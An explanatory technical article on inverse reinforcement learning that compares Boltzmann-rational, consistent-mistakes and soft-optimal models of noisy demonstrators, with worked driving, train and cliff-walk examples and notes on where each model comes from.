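# Noisy demonstrators who do or do not anticipate their own future randomness

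## What does a learner assume when it treats a demonstrator as noisy?

Reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning, is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. A program, the learner, observes the actions of a person or other agent, the demonstrator, and searches for a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) that would explain them. Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the problem for control engineering in 1964, and economists have also studied how to infer preferences from sequences of choices. In computer science, its main use is to give machines goals that are hard to write down by hand. For example, nobody has a formula for a well-cleaned table, but a robot could infer the goal from recordings of people cleaning one.

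People make mistakes, so the learner needs a model of how the demonstrator errs. In the two most common models, the demonstrator chooses somewhat at random, with better actions more likely than worse ones. In one, the demonstrator plans as if all their later choices will be right, while in the other they take their own later randomness into account. Which model the learner uses can change what it concludes people want.

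Route planning on a phone is an everyday use of reward inference. Drivers weigh time against distance, hills, safety, scenery and road condition, and few of them could say how much each matters to them. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) inferred these weights from 110 million trips that people made with navigation switched on. In nine test cities, the route with the shortest predicted time exactly matched the driver's route on only 40% of car trips. The best inferred reward function raised that to 50%. In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed one useful road as private because of a gate that never closes, which added a large penalty for using it. The learner offset this penalty by sharply raising the reward for the gated stretch.

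In the other half of the trips, drivers may have departed from the predicted route because they cared about something the map leaves out, or because they missed a turn. Barnes and colleagues discarded trips with loops or poor GPS traces, but they still expect that some of their inferred rewards do not reflect what travellers prefer.

### States, actions and optimal Q-values

Most work on reward inference models the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. In each state the demonstrator picks an action, which brings a reward and leads, sometimes randomly, to a next state. On Google's road map, a state is a stretch of road, an action is a turn onto another stretch, and every reward is zero or negative because driving takes time and effort until the car arrives. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner sees actions sampled from the demonstrator's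 policy and must infer the reward from them.

Later rewards often count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. The road model and the examples below don't use discounting.

The usual way to compare actions is by their optimal Q-values. The optimal Q-value Q*(s,a) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from taking action a in state s and choosing optimally from then on. Suppose a driver at a junction can take the ring road, which reaches the destination in 10 minutes, or turn into town. The first street in town takes 4 minutes and ends at a second junction, where one route takes 7 more minutes and another takes 15. If each minute counts as a reward of −1 and nothing else matters, the ring road has an optimal Q-value of −10 and the turn into town has −11. The 15-minute route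 doesn't affect these values because an optimal driver would never take it.

### Why the learner cannot assume perfect behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to extract a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". An optimal demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q-value, so a single suboptimal action violates the assumption of optimality.

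A driver makes ten trips through the same junction, nine by the ring road and one through town. The learner considers two hypotheses: the driver cares only about minutes, which makes the ring road better by 1, or likes the old town enough to make that way better by 1. Under the first hypothesis, an optimal driver never turns into town, so the one trip through town has probability zero. The probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the single trips, so it is also zero. The second hypothesis fails in the same way on the other nine trips. The only reward functions left are those under which the two ways tie exactly, including the function that is zero everywhere, for which any behaviour is optimal. Because of one slip, the learner can no longer use the other nine trips as evidence that the driver prefers the ring road.

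Different people in the same observed state typically make different choices, and a model with one best action per state cannot account for that. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the economic and machine-learning literature, calls this "statistical degeneracy". Economists usually add randomness to the model by supposing that each person sees something the observer does not, so an occasional trip through town need not be a mistake. Machine-learning researchers have more often treated such a trip as a mistake.

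### The softmax and β

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a method that did not require an infallible expert. They assumed that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward and follows the same policy throughout, and they made the probability of an action grow exponentially with its optimal Q-value:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s,a′)), where the sum runs over all actions a′ open to the demonstrator in state s.

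This choice rule is a softmax. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the demonstrator favors higher-value actions, and Ramachandran and Amir describe it as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to pick good actions. The demonstrator chooses uniformly at random when β = 0 and becomes optimal as β grows without limit. The rule is still widely used. For example, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) adopt it in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as the "standard Boltzmann rationality model".

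With two actions, only the gap between their values matters, and the demonstrator chooses the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)). At β = 1, if the ring road is better by 1, the driver takes it 73% of the time and turns into town 27% of the time.

| β | Chance of the better action, gap of 1 | Chance of the better action, gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% |
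| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.99% |

Large mistakes are rarer than small ones, which seems right for people. The table also shows that β and the gap matter only through their product. A driver with β = 3 and a gap of 1 behaves like a driver with β = 1 and a gap of 3. The learner cannot tell a careful driver with a mild preference from a careless driver with a strong one from choices at this junction alone.

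The learner can now account for all ten trips. At β = 1, each trip by the ring road multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by about 2.7, and each trip through town divides them by the same amount. After nine trips by the ring road and one through town, the odds are roughly 3,000 to 1 that the driver prefers the ring road. The learner can also estimate how strong the preference is. If β is 1, a driver who takes the ring road nine times in ten most likely has a gap of about 2.2. Because the learner infers the strength of the preference from the rate of mistakes, it will misjudge the driver's preferences if it has the wrong model of those mistakes.

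A learner that sets β wrongly infers rewards less accurately. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people of varying reliability in small grid worlds. They compared a learner that fixed β at 1 with one that first estimated it from choices under a known reward. The fixed value did much worse when the simulated people were very noisy. Overestimating β hurt more than underestimating it, because a learner with a high β rules out almost every reward function under which the observed choice was not the best one, and so becomes confident even when the choice was a mistake. They advise erring on the low side. They also found that a softmax with a fitted β works tolerably well for many systematic biases, even though it does not describe them.

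In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that models only random noise can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

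The learner has to assume something about how the demonstrator plans, because it can't work this out from the demonstrator's choices alone. Shah and colleagues recount a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that any behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable account of how the person plans. For example, someone who pursues a goal perfectly makes the same choices as someone who has the opposite goal and pursues it as badly as possible.

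### What the demonstrator expects of its own later choices

The optimal Q-value assumes that every later choice is optimal, but the demonstrator in the softmax model doesn't always choose optimally. A driver who sometimes takes the wrong turn at the first junction will sometimes take the wrong one at the second, and may then face the 15-minute route that the value of −11 left out. Does the driver allow for that possible mistake when deciding whether to turn into town?

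The softmax turns values into choices whether or not those values account for the agent's later mistakes, so assuming a softmax doesn't determine whether the agent anticipates them. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) note about their own model that expected future utility depends on what the agent assumes about how it will make future choices.

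*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with connections that is slightly faster if every connection works and slower if one fails. An optimal traveller might take the connections, but one with ordinary human limits may well prefer the direct train because less can go wrong.

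In an invented example, the direct train takes 60 minutes and the other route takes 55, with two changes. Each missed connection adds 30 minutes. The trains are punctual, so the traveller misses a connection only by choosing badly, for instance by stopping for coffee. (If the trains ran late, even a perfect traveller would face the delay, and the optimal Q-values would already include it.) With β at about 0.073 per minute, the traveller makes this mistake at one change in ten.

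A traveller who expects to make both changes without fail values the faster route at −55 and picks it 59% of the time. A traveller with the same tastes and the same β, who allows for a one-in-ten chance of missing each change, expects the journey to take 61 minutes and picks it 48% of the time. If a learner watches the second traveller over many trips but assumes that this traveller also expects to make both changes without fail, it has to explain the 48% by concluding that the traveller finds the faster route slightly worse than the direct train. It therefore wrongly infers that the traveller has a dislike of changing trains equivalent to about six minutes of travel time.

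Evans and colleagues study a similar distinction, with temptation in place of random error. In one example, Alice and Beth both want to eat at a vegetarian café, but both will give in if they come too close to a doughnut shop. Alice does not foresee this, so she takes the short way past the shop and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth foresees it and walks the long way round. An observer who did not account for temptation might conclude that Alice prefers doughnuts and Beth enjoys walking. In another example, a person eats at the doughnut shop two times out of three. A learner that allows for temptation still assigns a 59% probability to the person preferring the café, while one that ignores temptation infers a preference for doughnuts.

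Researchers use "Boltzmann-rational" for two different kinds of demonstrator. Skalse and Abate use it for one that applies a softmax to optimal Q-values and therefore ignores its own future noise, and so do Shah and colleagues. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) uses it for an expert that maximises reward together with the randomness of its own policy, and therefore plans differently. The first meaning is narrower and more useful.

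Models of noisy demonstrators differ in what the demonstrator expects of its own later choices. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses noisily now but plans as if every later choice will be optimal. In Barnes and colleagues' description of the road models, such a driver rates a turn by the best route that begins with it. Other demonstrators plan for their own later randomness. In the best-known model of this kind, the maximum-causal-entropy model, the driver rates a turn by all the routes that begin with it. Skalse and Abate suggest that this model roughly captures the caution of the traveller who takes the direct train, but whether it does depends on whether later randomness lowers or raises a choice's value in the model.

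## How does each kind of noisy agent value the future?

A demonstrator who plans ahead rates an action by the reward it brings at once plus the value of the state it leads to:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), where the sum is over the possible next states s′, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to s′.

The demonstrator then applies a softmax to these Q-values. Three models of noisy demonstrators share both steps and differ only in V, the value of a state in which the demonstrator will choose again.

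- The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator counts the best action only: V(s) = max Q(s,a).
- The consistent-mistakes demonstrator averages over its own noisy choices: V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a).
- The soft-optimal demonstrator, which is the one in the maximum-causal-entropy model, uses V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s,a)).

The maximum and the sums are over the actions available in state s, and the logarithm is natural. Each rule is recursive, because V depends on Q in the same state and Q depends on V in the next state. If the problem has a last step, V is zero after it, and the calculation runs backwards from there.

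The three models differ only in how they handle choice noise, which is randomness in which action the demonstrator picks. All three account for execution noise, which is randomness in how a chosen action turns out, by averaging over next states.

### Two junctions worked by hand

The driver from the earlier example can take the ring road, which takes 10 minutes, or drive 4 minutes into town to a second junction, where one route takes 7 more minutes and another takes 15. With β set to 0.2 per minute, the driver is fairly careless.

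At the second junction the routes differ by 8 minutes, so under the softmax all three drivers take the slow one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(0.2 × 8)), or 17%. The probability is the same for each because no choices follow. The drivers differ in the value they assign to the second junction while they are still at the first.

The Boltzmann-rational driver values the junction at −7, the negative of the travel time by the better route. The consistent-mistakes driver expects to take the slow route 17% of the time, so values the junction at 0.832 × (−7) + 0.168 × (−15) = −8.3. The soft-optimal driver values it at 5 × log(exp(−1.4) + exp(−3)) = −6.1.

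The turn into town is worth −11.0 to the Boltzmann-rational driver, −12.3 to the consistent-mistakes driver and −10.1 to the soft-optimal driver, including the 4 minutes it takes to get there. The ring road is worth −10 to all three. The drivers have the same tastes, β and map, but they turn into town on 45%, 38% and 50% of trips respectively.

### The entropy bonus

The soft-optimal driver values the second junction at −6.1, which is higher than the value of the best route out of it. The difference comes from the randomness of the driver's own choice there, and a few lines of algebra give its size.

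By the definition of the soft-optimal V, the sum in the denominator of the softmax equals exp(β V(s)). The probability of an action is therefore exp(β (Q(s,a) − V(s))). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

V(s) = Q(s,a) − (1/β) log π(a|s).

This is true of every action, so it is also true of their average, weighted by how often the demonstrator takes each one:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + H/β, where H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

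H is the entropy of the choice, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is. It is zero when one action is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when n actions are equally likely. At the second junction H is 0.45, so the bonus is 0.45 / 0.2 = 2.3 minutes. Adding this to −8.3 gives −6.1 (up to rounding).

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore describe this demonstrator as maximising its return plus a bonus for randomising between actions. The softmax is the best policy for that goal. If the demonstrator chose with any other probabilities p, its average Q plus the bonus would be V(s) − D/β, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from the softmax, which is positive. Choosing the best action every time would earn a higher average reward but a lower total, because it would earn no bonus.

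The bonus covers only the randomness in the agent's own choices. Gleave and Toyer warn against using the entropy of the whole trajectory (the full sequence of states and actions), because that would also count the randomness of the world and draw the agent towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Causal entropy avoids this by summing only the entropy of the agent's choice at each step, given the state it is in.

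For any given set of Q-values, the consistent-mistakes value is at most the Boltzmann-rational value, which is at most the soft-optimal value. The consistent-mistakes value is an average of the Q-values, so it cannot exceed their maximum, which is the Boltzmann-rational value. The soft-optimal value is at least the maximum because the sum inside its logarithm includes the term for the best action and every other term is positive. It exceeds the maximum by at most (log n)/β.

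Even when each demonstrator computes its own Q-values backwards from the end, the consistent-mistakes values are at most the optimal ones, and the optimal ones are at most the soft-optimal ones. The first inequality holds because the consistent-mistakes values are the expected returns of an actual policy, and no policy has a higher expected return than the optimal one. The second holds because the soft-optimal values are at least as high as the optimal ones at the last choice, and each step backwards preserves this.

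### Does anticipated noise make an agent cautious?

A softmax depends only on the differences between action values, so the order of the three demonstrators' values does not determine which action each one prefers. If every action led to states with the same correction for later noise, the corrections would cancel and all three demonstrators would behave alike. In the driver's case, the corrections do not cancel because the ring road has no further junctions.

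A traveller choosing between a direct train and a faster route with two changes is in a similar position. A Boltzmann-rational traveller expects to make both changes without fail and picks the faster route 59% of the time. A consistent-mistakes traveller allows for mistakes and picks it 48% of the time. A soft-optimal traveller picks it 64% of the time, because each change adds a net 1.4 minutes of value compared with making the change for certain. Anticipating later noise therefore makes the consistent-mistakes traveller more cautious and the soft-optimal traveller less cautious.

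A soft-optimal demonstrator can still look cautious in other settings, because its bonus is larger when it has several good actions to choose from than when it has one good action and one terrible one. Suppose that both routes from the driver's second junction take 7 minutes. The driver can no longer make a mistake there, so the consistent-mistakes driver agrees with the Boltzmann-rational one and turns into town on 45% of trips. The soft-optimal driver does so on 62%, because the entropy bonus for choosing between two routes is largest when they are equally good.

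The 62% can also be calculated from the probabilities of whole routes. When outcomes are deterministic and there is no discounting, the probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its turns. In the soft-optimal model, each turn has probability exp(β (Q − V)). The intermediate values cancel in the product, so the probability of a route is proportional to exp(β × total reward of the route). The driver in effect applies one softmax to all the routes. If two of the three routes begin with the turn into town, the probability of that turn is the sum of their probabilities.

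The same shortcut reproduces the earlier result. For routes of 10, 11 and 19 minutes the weights are exp(−2), exp(−2.2) and exp(−3.8), which gives the ring road 50%, the short way through town 41% and the long way 8%.

### When the three agree

V plays no part in the last choice, so the three demonstrators behave the same way there. A one-shot decision, such as picking one of two meals, is always a last choice. An experiment made up of such decisions can show that people choose by a softmax, but not which of the three models fits them.

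They also converge as β grows, because a demonstrator who rarely errs has little noise to anticipate. The table shows how often each driver turns into town when the routes from the second junction take 7 and 15 minutes.

| β per minute | Boltzmann-rational | Consistent-mistakes | Soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.05 | 49% | 45% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 38% | 50% |
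| 0.5 | 38% | 36% | 38% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |

All three drivers choose at random when β is zero, as in the top row. The row may still be surprising because the soft-optimal driver chooses at random among whole routes, and two of the three routes go through town.

How fast the differences vanish depends on the choice. With two actions, the consistent-mistakes demonstrator expects to lose gap / (1 + exp(β × gap)) through error, which shrinks exponentially as β grows. Song, Parr and Carin (2018), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, prove that the full recursion also approaches the optimal one exponentially fast. The soft-optimal surplus shrinks just as quickly if one action is clearly the best, but if n actions tie for best, the surplus is at least (log n)/β. With two 7-minute routes from the second junction and β = 1, the soft-optimal driver turns into town on 42% of trips, compared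 with 27% for the other two drivers.

### Self-fulfilling expectations

When a problem has a fixed last step, each recursion has exactly one solution. When there is no last step, the value of a state can depend on itself, so a demonstrator's values must be a fixed point of the recursion, meaning that putting them into the right-hand side gives the same values back. The consistent-mistakes demonstrator can have more than one fixed point.

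To see why, suppose a person repeatedly chooses between stopping, which gives no reward and ends the episode, and carrying on, which gives a reward of 0.2 and leads back to the same choice. Let β be 1 and, unlike in the examples so far, let the discount factor γ be 0.98. Someone who always carried on would receive a total discounted reward of 0.2 / (1 − 0.98) = 10.

If the person expects to carry on almost without fail, carrying on is worth about 10. With a gap that large, the softmax stops only about once in 20,000 choices, so the expectation is correct. If the person instead expects to stop 37% of the time, carrying on is worth only 0.2 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.63) = 0.52. With a gap that small, the softmax does stop 37% of the time, so this expectation is also correct. (A third solution lies near 3, but repeated updating moves away from it.) Expecting fewer later mistakes makes the good action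 more valuable, which makes mistakes rarer, so both confidence and pessimism can be self-fulfilling.

By contrast, the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal demonstrators both value carrying on at about 10, whatever guess the calculation starts from. This is because their recursions are contractions when γ is below 1. Each round of updating shrinks the gap between any two sets of guesses to at most γ times its previous size, so all guesses converge to the same values.

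In the soft-optimal recursion, if no Q-value in a state changes by more than d, the state's value changes by at most d. Each term exp(βQ) changes by at most a factor of exp(βd), so their sum does too, and taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives the bound. The average in the consistent-mistakes recursion can change by more than d. For example, with β = 1 and Q-values of 0 and −2, the average is −0.24. Raising the better Q-value from 0 to 1 raises the average by 1.10, to 0.86, because the better action is now worth more and the demonstrator also takes it more often.

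Michael Littman showed in 1996 that this recursion need not be a contraction. In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) gave what they believe is the first published example with two distinct fixed points. The example has two states, one of which ends the episode, and a discount factor of 0.98. Both fixed points exist for a range of β. When Asadi and Littman ran SARSA, a learning algorithm that updates its estimates from the actions it takes, at β = 16.55, the estimates kept jumping between the two fixed points.

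Song and colleagues prove that repeated updating cannot leave the values above the optimal ones in the long run, even if it never converges. They also bound how far below optimal the values can fall, but this bound is loose when γ is close to 1. In the example of stopping and carrying on, the pessimistic solution is about a twentieth of the optimal value.

When there are several solutions, a reward function and a β no longer determine how the demonstrator behaves. This complicates reward inference, because a learner that sees someone stop after three rounds cannot calculate how likely that was without also assuming which solution describes the person's behavior. Giving the task a fixed length removes the problem.

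Asadi and Littman propose replacing the average with an operator called mellowmax, which takes the logarithm of the mean of the exponentials instead of their sum. It equals the soft-optimal value minus (log n)/β. For a given state, that constant is the same whatever the guesses are, so the same proof shows that each operator has a single fixed point.

The constant does matter when actions lead to states with different numbers of choices. A driver who used mellowmax would value the second junction at −9.5, below even the consistent-mistakes driver, and would turn into town on only 33% of trips. Whether a formula of this kind makes later choices attractive or unattractive depends on which kind of choice receives no bonus or penalty. Mellowmax subtracts value for any departure from uniformly random choice, while the soft-optimal formula adds value for any departure from certainty.

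### Where the models come from and what people call them

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method of 2007 is the usual reference for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

The consistent-mistakes demonstrator appeared at about the same time in cognitive science. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe tried to explain how people guess the goal of someone they are watching. They assumed that observers see the agent as a noisy planner, and they defined the value of a state as the expected total cost of reaching the goal while following that same noisy policy. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), sixteen people watched animated "aliens" walk through simple mazes and rated where each was heading. A model in which the alien could change its goal matched the ratings with a correlation of up to 0.98, against at most 0.83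 for a model with one fixed goal. Both models contained the consistent-mistakes recursion, so the comparison is evidence about how observers think of goals, but it does not show that observers expect agents to foresee their own errors or that agents actually foresee them.

Evans and colleagues wrote the same recursion as a short program with two functions. One function, the agent, chooses an action by a softmax over expected utilities. The other computes an action's expected utility by simulating the next state and calling the agent function to predict what the agent would do there. The functions call each other until the episode ends. Even Alice, their walker who fails to foresee that she will give in to the doughnut shop, foresees her random slips, because the later self she simulates also chooses by a softmax.

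In the program, this demonstrator differs from the Boltzmann-rational one in the β of the simulated later self. Setting that β to infinity, and leaving the present self's unchanged, would describe a Boltzmann-rational agent. A finite value above the present self's β would describe someone who expects to err later, but less often than they really will.

Brian Ziebart introduced the maximum-causal-entropy model, which Gleave and Toyer in 2022 called the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. The learner measures certain totals in the demonstrations, such as minutes driven or hills climbed, and looks for a policy that produces the same totals on average. Many policies do, so the learner picks the one with the highest causal entropy, which assumes the least beyond the data. The solution gives each total a weight, which acts as its reward, and the resulting policy is the soft-optimal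 one for those rewards. Entropy originally represented the learner's ignorance rather than a theory of how people plan, so treating it as something the demonstrator seeks is an additional assumption.

The names don't reliably show which recursion a paper uses. Researchers have used "Boltzmann" for all three. Skalse and Abate use "Boltzmann-rational" in the narrow sense, while *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* uses it for Ziebart's demonstrator. That paper's formulas have no β because the scale of the reward has the same effect. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe noted in 2007 that people sometimes call their consistent-mistakes policy a "Boltzmann policy", while Evans and colleagues call theirs the "optimal agent".

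Verbal descriptions can be just as ambiguous. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes agents whose actions follow a softmax of the expected value of each action, which is true of all three demonstrators. The reliable way to identify a model is to check whether its formula for the value of the next state contains a maximum, an average or the logarithm of a sum.

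## When do the agents behave differently near a cliff edge?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The cliff walk, a standard textbook example, shows what happens when an agent does or does not allow for its own mistakes. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid twelve squares wide and four high, and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, but stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start.

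The agent always moves in the direction it chooses, so the only randomness is in how it chooses. At each step, it has a 90% chance of taking the action it currently rates highest and a 10% chance of picking one of the four directions at random. This is the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1.

The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff. A random move points down one time in four, so the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling at each square along the edge, or about 22% over all ten. Walking one row further from the edge would add only two steps.

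Whether the agent learns to keep away from the edge depends on how it updates its Q-values. After each step, it adjusts the value of the action it took towards the reward it received plus a value for the next state. For that next-state value, the Q-learning algorithm uses the highest Q-value in the next state, while SARSA uses the Q-value of the action the agent takes next, even if that action is random. So Q-learning learns the path along the edge, and SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid.

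Q-learning learns the right values for an agent that never acts at random. Its agent sometimes does, so it keeps falling off the cliff and collects less reward than the SARSA agent. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both agents end up taking the path along the edge, which is then the best one.

Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, repeated the comparison with more noise, setting ε to 0.3. The Q-learning agent still learned to walk right above the cliff, while the SARSA agent kept a safe distance. Jensen also calculated what each square is worth to an agent that moves entirely at random. Squares near the cliff had low values even when close to the goal, because such an agent often falls before reaching it.

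*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that SARSA is on-policy because it evaluates the policy that generates its data, while Q-learning is off-policy because it evaluates a different one. The difference also matters outside toy grids. *Language-Conditioned Offline RL for Multi-Robot Navigation* (2024) uses the cliff walk to explain why SARSA can outperform learning with a maximum in practice, even though the maximum should give better policies in theory.

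Q-learning's update contains the same maximum as the Boltzmann-rational agent's value for a state. SARSA's update, averaged over many visits, contains the same average as the consistent-mistakes agent's value. But the agents in the cliff walk err at a fixed rate, whereas the demonstrators in reward inference err by a softmax. This difference changes how the demonstrators behave near the edge, so the parallel does not establish that a consistent-mistakes demonstrator keeps away from cliffs and a Boltzmann-rational one does not.

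### G-learning on the same cliff

The soft-optimal agent is also closely related to G-learning, a learning algorithm that Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) proposed in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*. G-learning penalizes the agent for departing from a default policy, and Fox and colleagues call this penalty the information cost. If the default is uniformly random, the penalty in a state is zero when the agent chooses uniformly at random and largest when it always chooses the same action. The resulting value of a state is the mellowmax value from the previous section.

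Fox and colleagues compared Q-learning, G-learning and Expected SARSA, a version of SARSA that averages over the possible next actions instead of using the one the agent takes. In their cliff walk, each step carried a penalty of 1 and a fall carried a penalty of only 5. All three agents acted ε-greedily with ε = 0.1, so they differed only in the values they learned. The researchers counted how often each agent visited each square during the first 250,000 steps. The Q-learning agent tended to walk along the edge. Expected SARSA quickly learned to avoid it, and G-learning avoided it even better.

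G-learning is off-policy, like Q-learning, so its caution needs a different explanation from SARSA's. Near the cliff, an agent has to rule out downward moves, which incurs a high information penalty. Further away, it can move almost at random without much harm. The route away from the edge is longer, but early in learning its lower information penalty more than makes up for the extra steps.

G-learning's preference for the longer route depends on a low β. Fox and colleagues started β at zero and raised it by one millionth per step, so it reached only 0.25 by the end of the 250,000 steps. A softmax with that β, choosing between two actions whose values differ by 5, would pick the worse one 22% of the time. As β grows without limit, G-learning turns into Q-learning and the preference disappears.

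### Two paths with softmax slips

In a smaller example, we can calculate what all three demonstrators do when their slips follow a softmax. A walker chooses between an edge path and an inland path, each ten steps long. The inland path gives 1 less reward in total. At every step on the edge path, the walker chooses between "forward" and "slip". A slip reduces the reward by D, but the walker still moves forward, so the choice is the same at every step. β is 1 and there is no discounting.

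The table shows how often each walker takes the edge path. The percentages follow from the definitions of the three models and don't come from an experiment.

| Case | Cost of a slip, D | Actions at each inland step | Boltzmann-rational | Consistent-mistakes | Soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 10 | one | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| (b) | 1.28 | one | 73% | 14% | 97% |
| (c) | 10 | two, equally good | 73% | 73% | 0.3% |

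The Boltzmann-rational walker expects never to slip, so it always rates the edge path better by 1, and the softmax gives that path a 73% probability. Once on the edge, this walker slips as often as the other two.

In case (a), slipping loses so much reward that the softmax gives it a probability of only 1 / (1 + exp(10)), or about 1 in 22,000. The consistent-mistakes walker foresees an average loss of 0.0005 per step and 0.005 over the whole path, which is too little to matter. The soft-optimal walker's net bonus is smaller still. All three therefore behave alike beside the most dangerous drop in the table, where a reader who knows the textbook cliff walk might expect them to differ.

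In case (b), the penalty for a slip is about an eighth as large, and the walkers behave very differently. Each slips on 22% of edge steps. The consistent-mistakes walker foresees an average loss of 2.8 over ten steps, which is more than the 1 it would save, so it usually goes inland. The soft-optimal walker expects the same loss, 0.28 per step, but also counts an entropy bonus of 0.52 per step. This gives it a net gain of about 2.5 over ten steps, so the edge path looks better to it by 3.5 and it nearly always goes that way.

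Lack of foresight lowers the Boltzmann-rational walker's reward, as it does the Q-learning agent's. Counting only rewards in case (b), the Boltzmann-rational walker gets 1.3 less on average than someone who always walks inland. The consistent-mistakes walker gets 0.26 less. The soft-optimal walker does worst, getting 1.7 less, because it does not maximise reward alone.

### Which slips are worth avoiding?

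The consistent-mistakes walker's caution depends on the average loss it foresees at each step, given by the formula from the previous section:

L(D) = D / (1 + exp(βD)).

When D is small, slips are common but cheap. When D is large, they are expensive, but the exponential in the denominator makes them so rare that the average loss falls towards zero. The worst case lies between the two. Setting the derivative of L to zero gives

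exp(βD) × (βD − 1) = 1,

which holds at βD ≈ 1.28. Substituting this back into L gives a peak loss of (βD − 1)/β, or about 0.278/β. Case (b) sits at this peak.

The next table shows how the loss changes as the penalty for slipping grows, again with β = 1. The last column is for a different walker, who slips on 1% of edge steps regardless of the penalty, foresees this, and chooses between the two paths by the same softmax as the others.

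| Cost of a slip, D | Chance of a softmax slip | Average loss per step | Consistent-mistakes walker takes the edge | Walker with fixed 1% slips takes the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.19 | 29% | 72% |
| 1.28 | 22% | 0.28 | 14% | 71% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.14 | 40% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 | 66% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0005 | 73% | 50% |
| 100 | almost zero | almost zero | 73% | 0.01% |

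The consistent-mistakes walker prefers the inland path only when the penalty for a slip is between about 0.23 and 3.5. Outside that range, the loss it expects from slips over ten steps is less than the edge path's advantage of 1. This walker would therefore take a detour to avoid many small stumbles on a muddy path, but not to avoid walking along a precipice.

The agent that anticipates its own errors will also give up only a limited amount of reward to avoid them. With β = 1, it expects to lose at most 2.8 over ten choices of this kind, however large or small the loss from a single error. The limit is higher when there are more ways to go wrong. With three equally bad actions at each step instead of one, the maximum expected loss per choice rises from 0.278/β to about 0.60/β.

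The number of choices also matters, and the modeller partly decides it. Suppose a modeller describes the edge path in case (a) as 10,000 tiny choices instead of ten, still with a loss of 10 for a slip at any of them. The foreseen loss is then 4.5, and the consistent-mistakes walker takes the edge only 3% of the time, even though the terrain is the same. A softmax gives an error rate per choice, so dividing the same walk into more choices gives the walker more opportunities to err, unless β changes to compensate.

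### Why fixed-rate slips are different

The walker with fixed 1% slips behaves as the textbook cliff walk would suggest. The loss it foresees grows in proportion to D, the loss from a single slip. When D is 10, the average loss over ten steps equals the 1 that the edge path saves, so the walker is indifferent between the paths. When D is 100, the average loss is 10, and the walker takes the edge path about once in 8,000 walks. A walker that had the same fixed slip rate but did not foresee its slips would still take the edge path 73% of the time.

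The agents behave differently near a cliff edge because their rules treat bad actions differently. *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of an artificial-intelligence textbook, notes that an ε-greedy agent treats all actions except the best one alike. When it acts at random, it is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a slightly slower route. A softmax agent's choice depends on the actions' values, so it hardly ever takes the most harmful ones.

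Lowering β does not reconcile the two agents, because a single β sets the rates of both disastrous and petty errors. The textbook agent steps down at the edge 2.5% of the time. For a softmax agent to choose a loss of 100 that often in a two-way choice, β would have to be about 0.037. At that β, it would take the shorter of two routes that differ by two steps only 52% of the time, so it would hardly be able to find its way to the goal.

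The consistent-mistakes model with a moderate β also doesn't predict that people will keep well back from a real precipice, even though they may well do so to allow for their own mistakes. A fixed rate of lapses would predict this behaviour, as would execution noise, such as a foot landing slightly to one side of where the walker meant to put it. All three models already allow for execution noise.

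### The attraction of harmless choices

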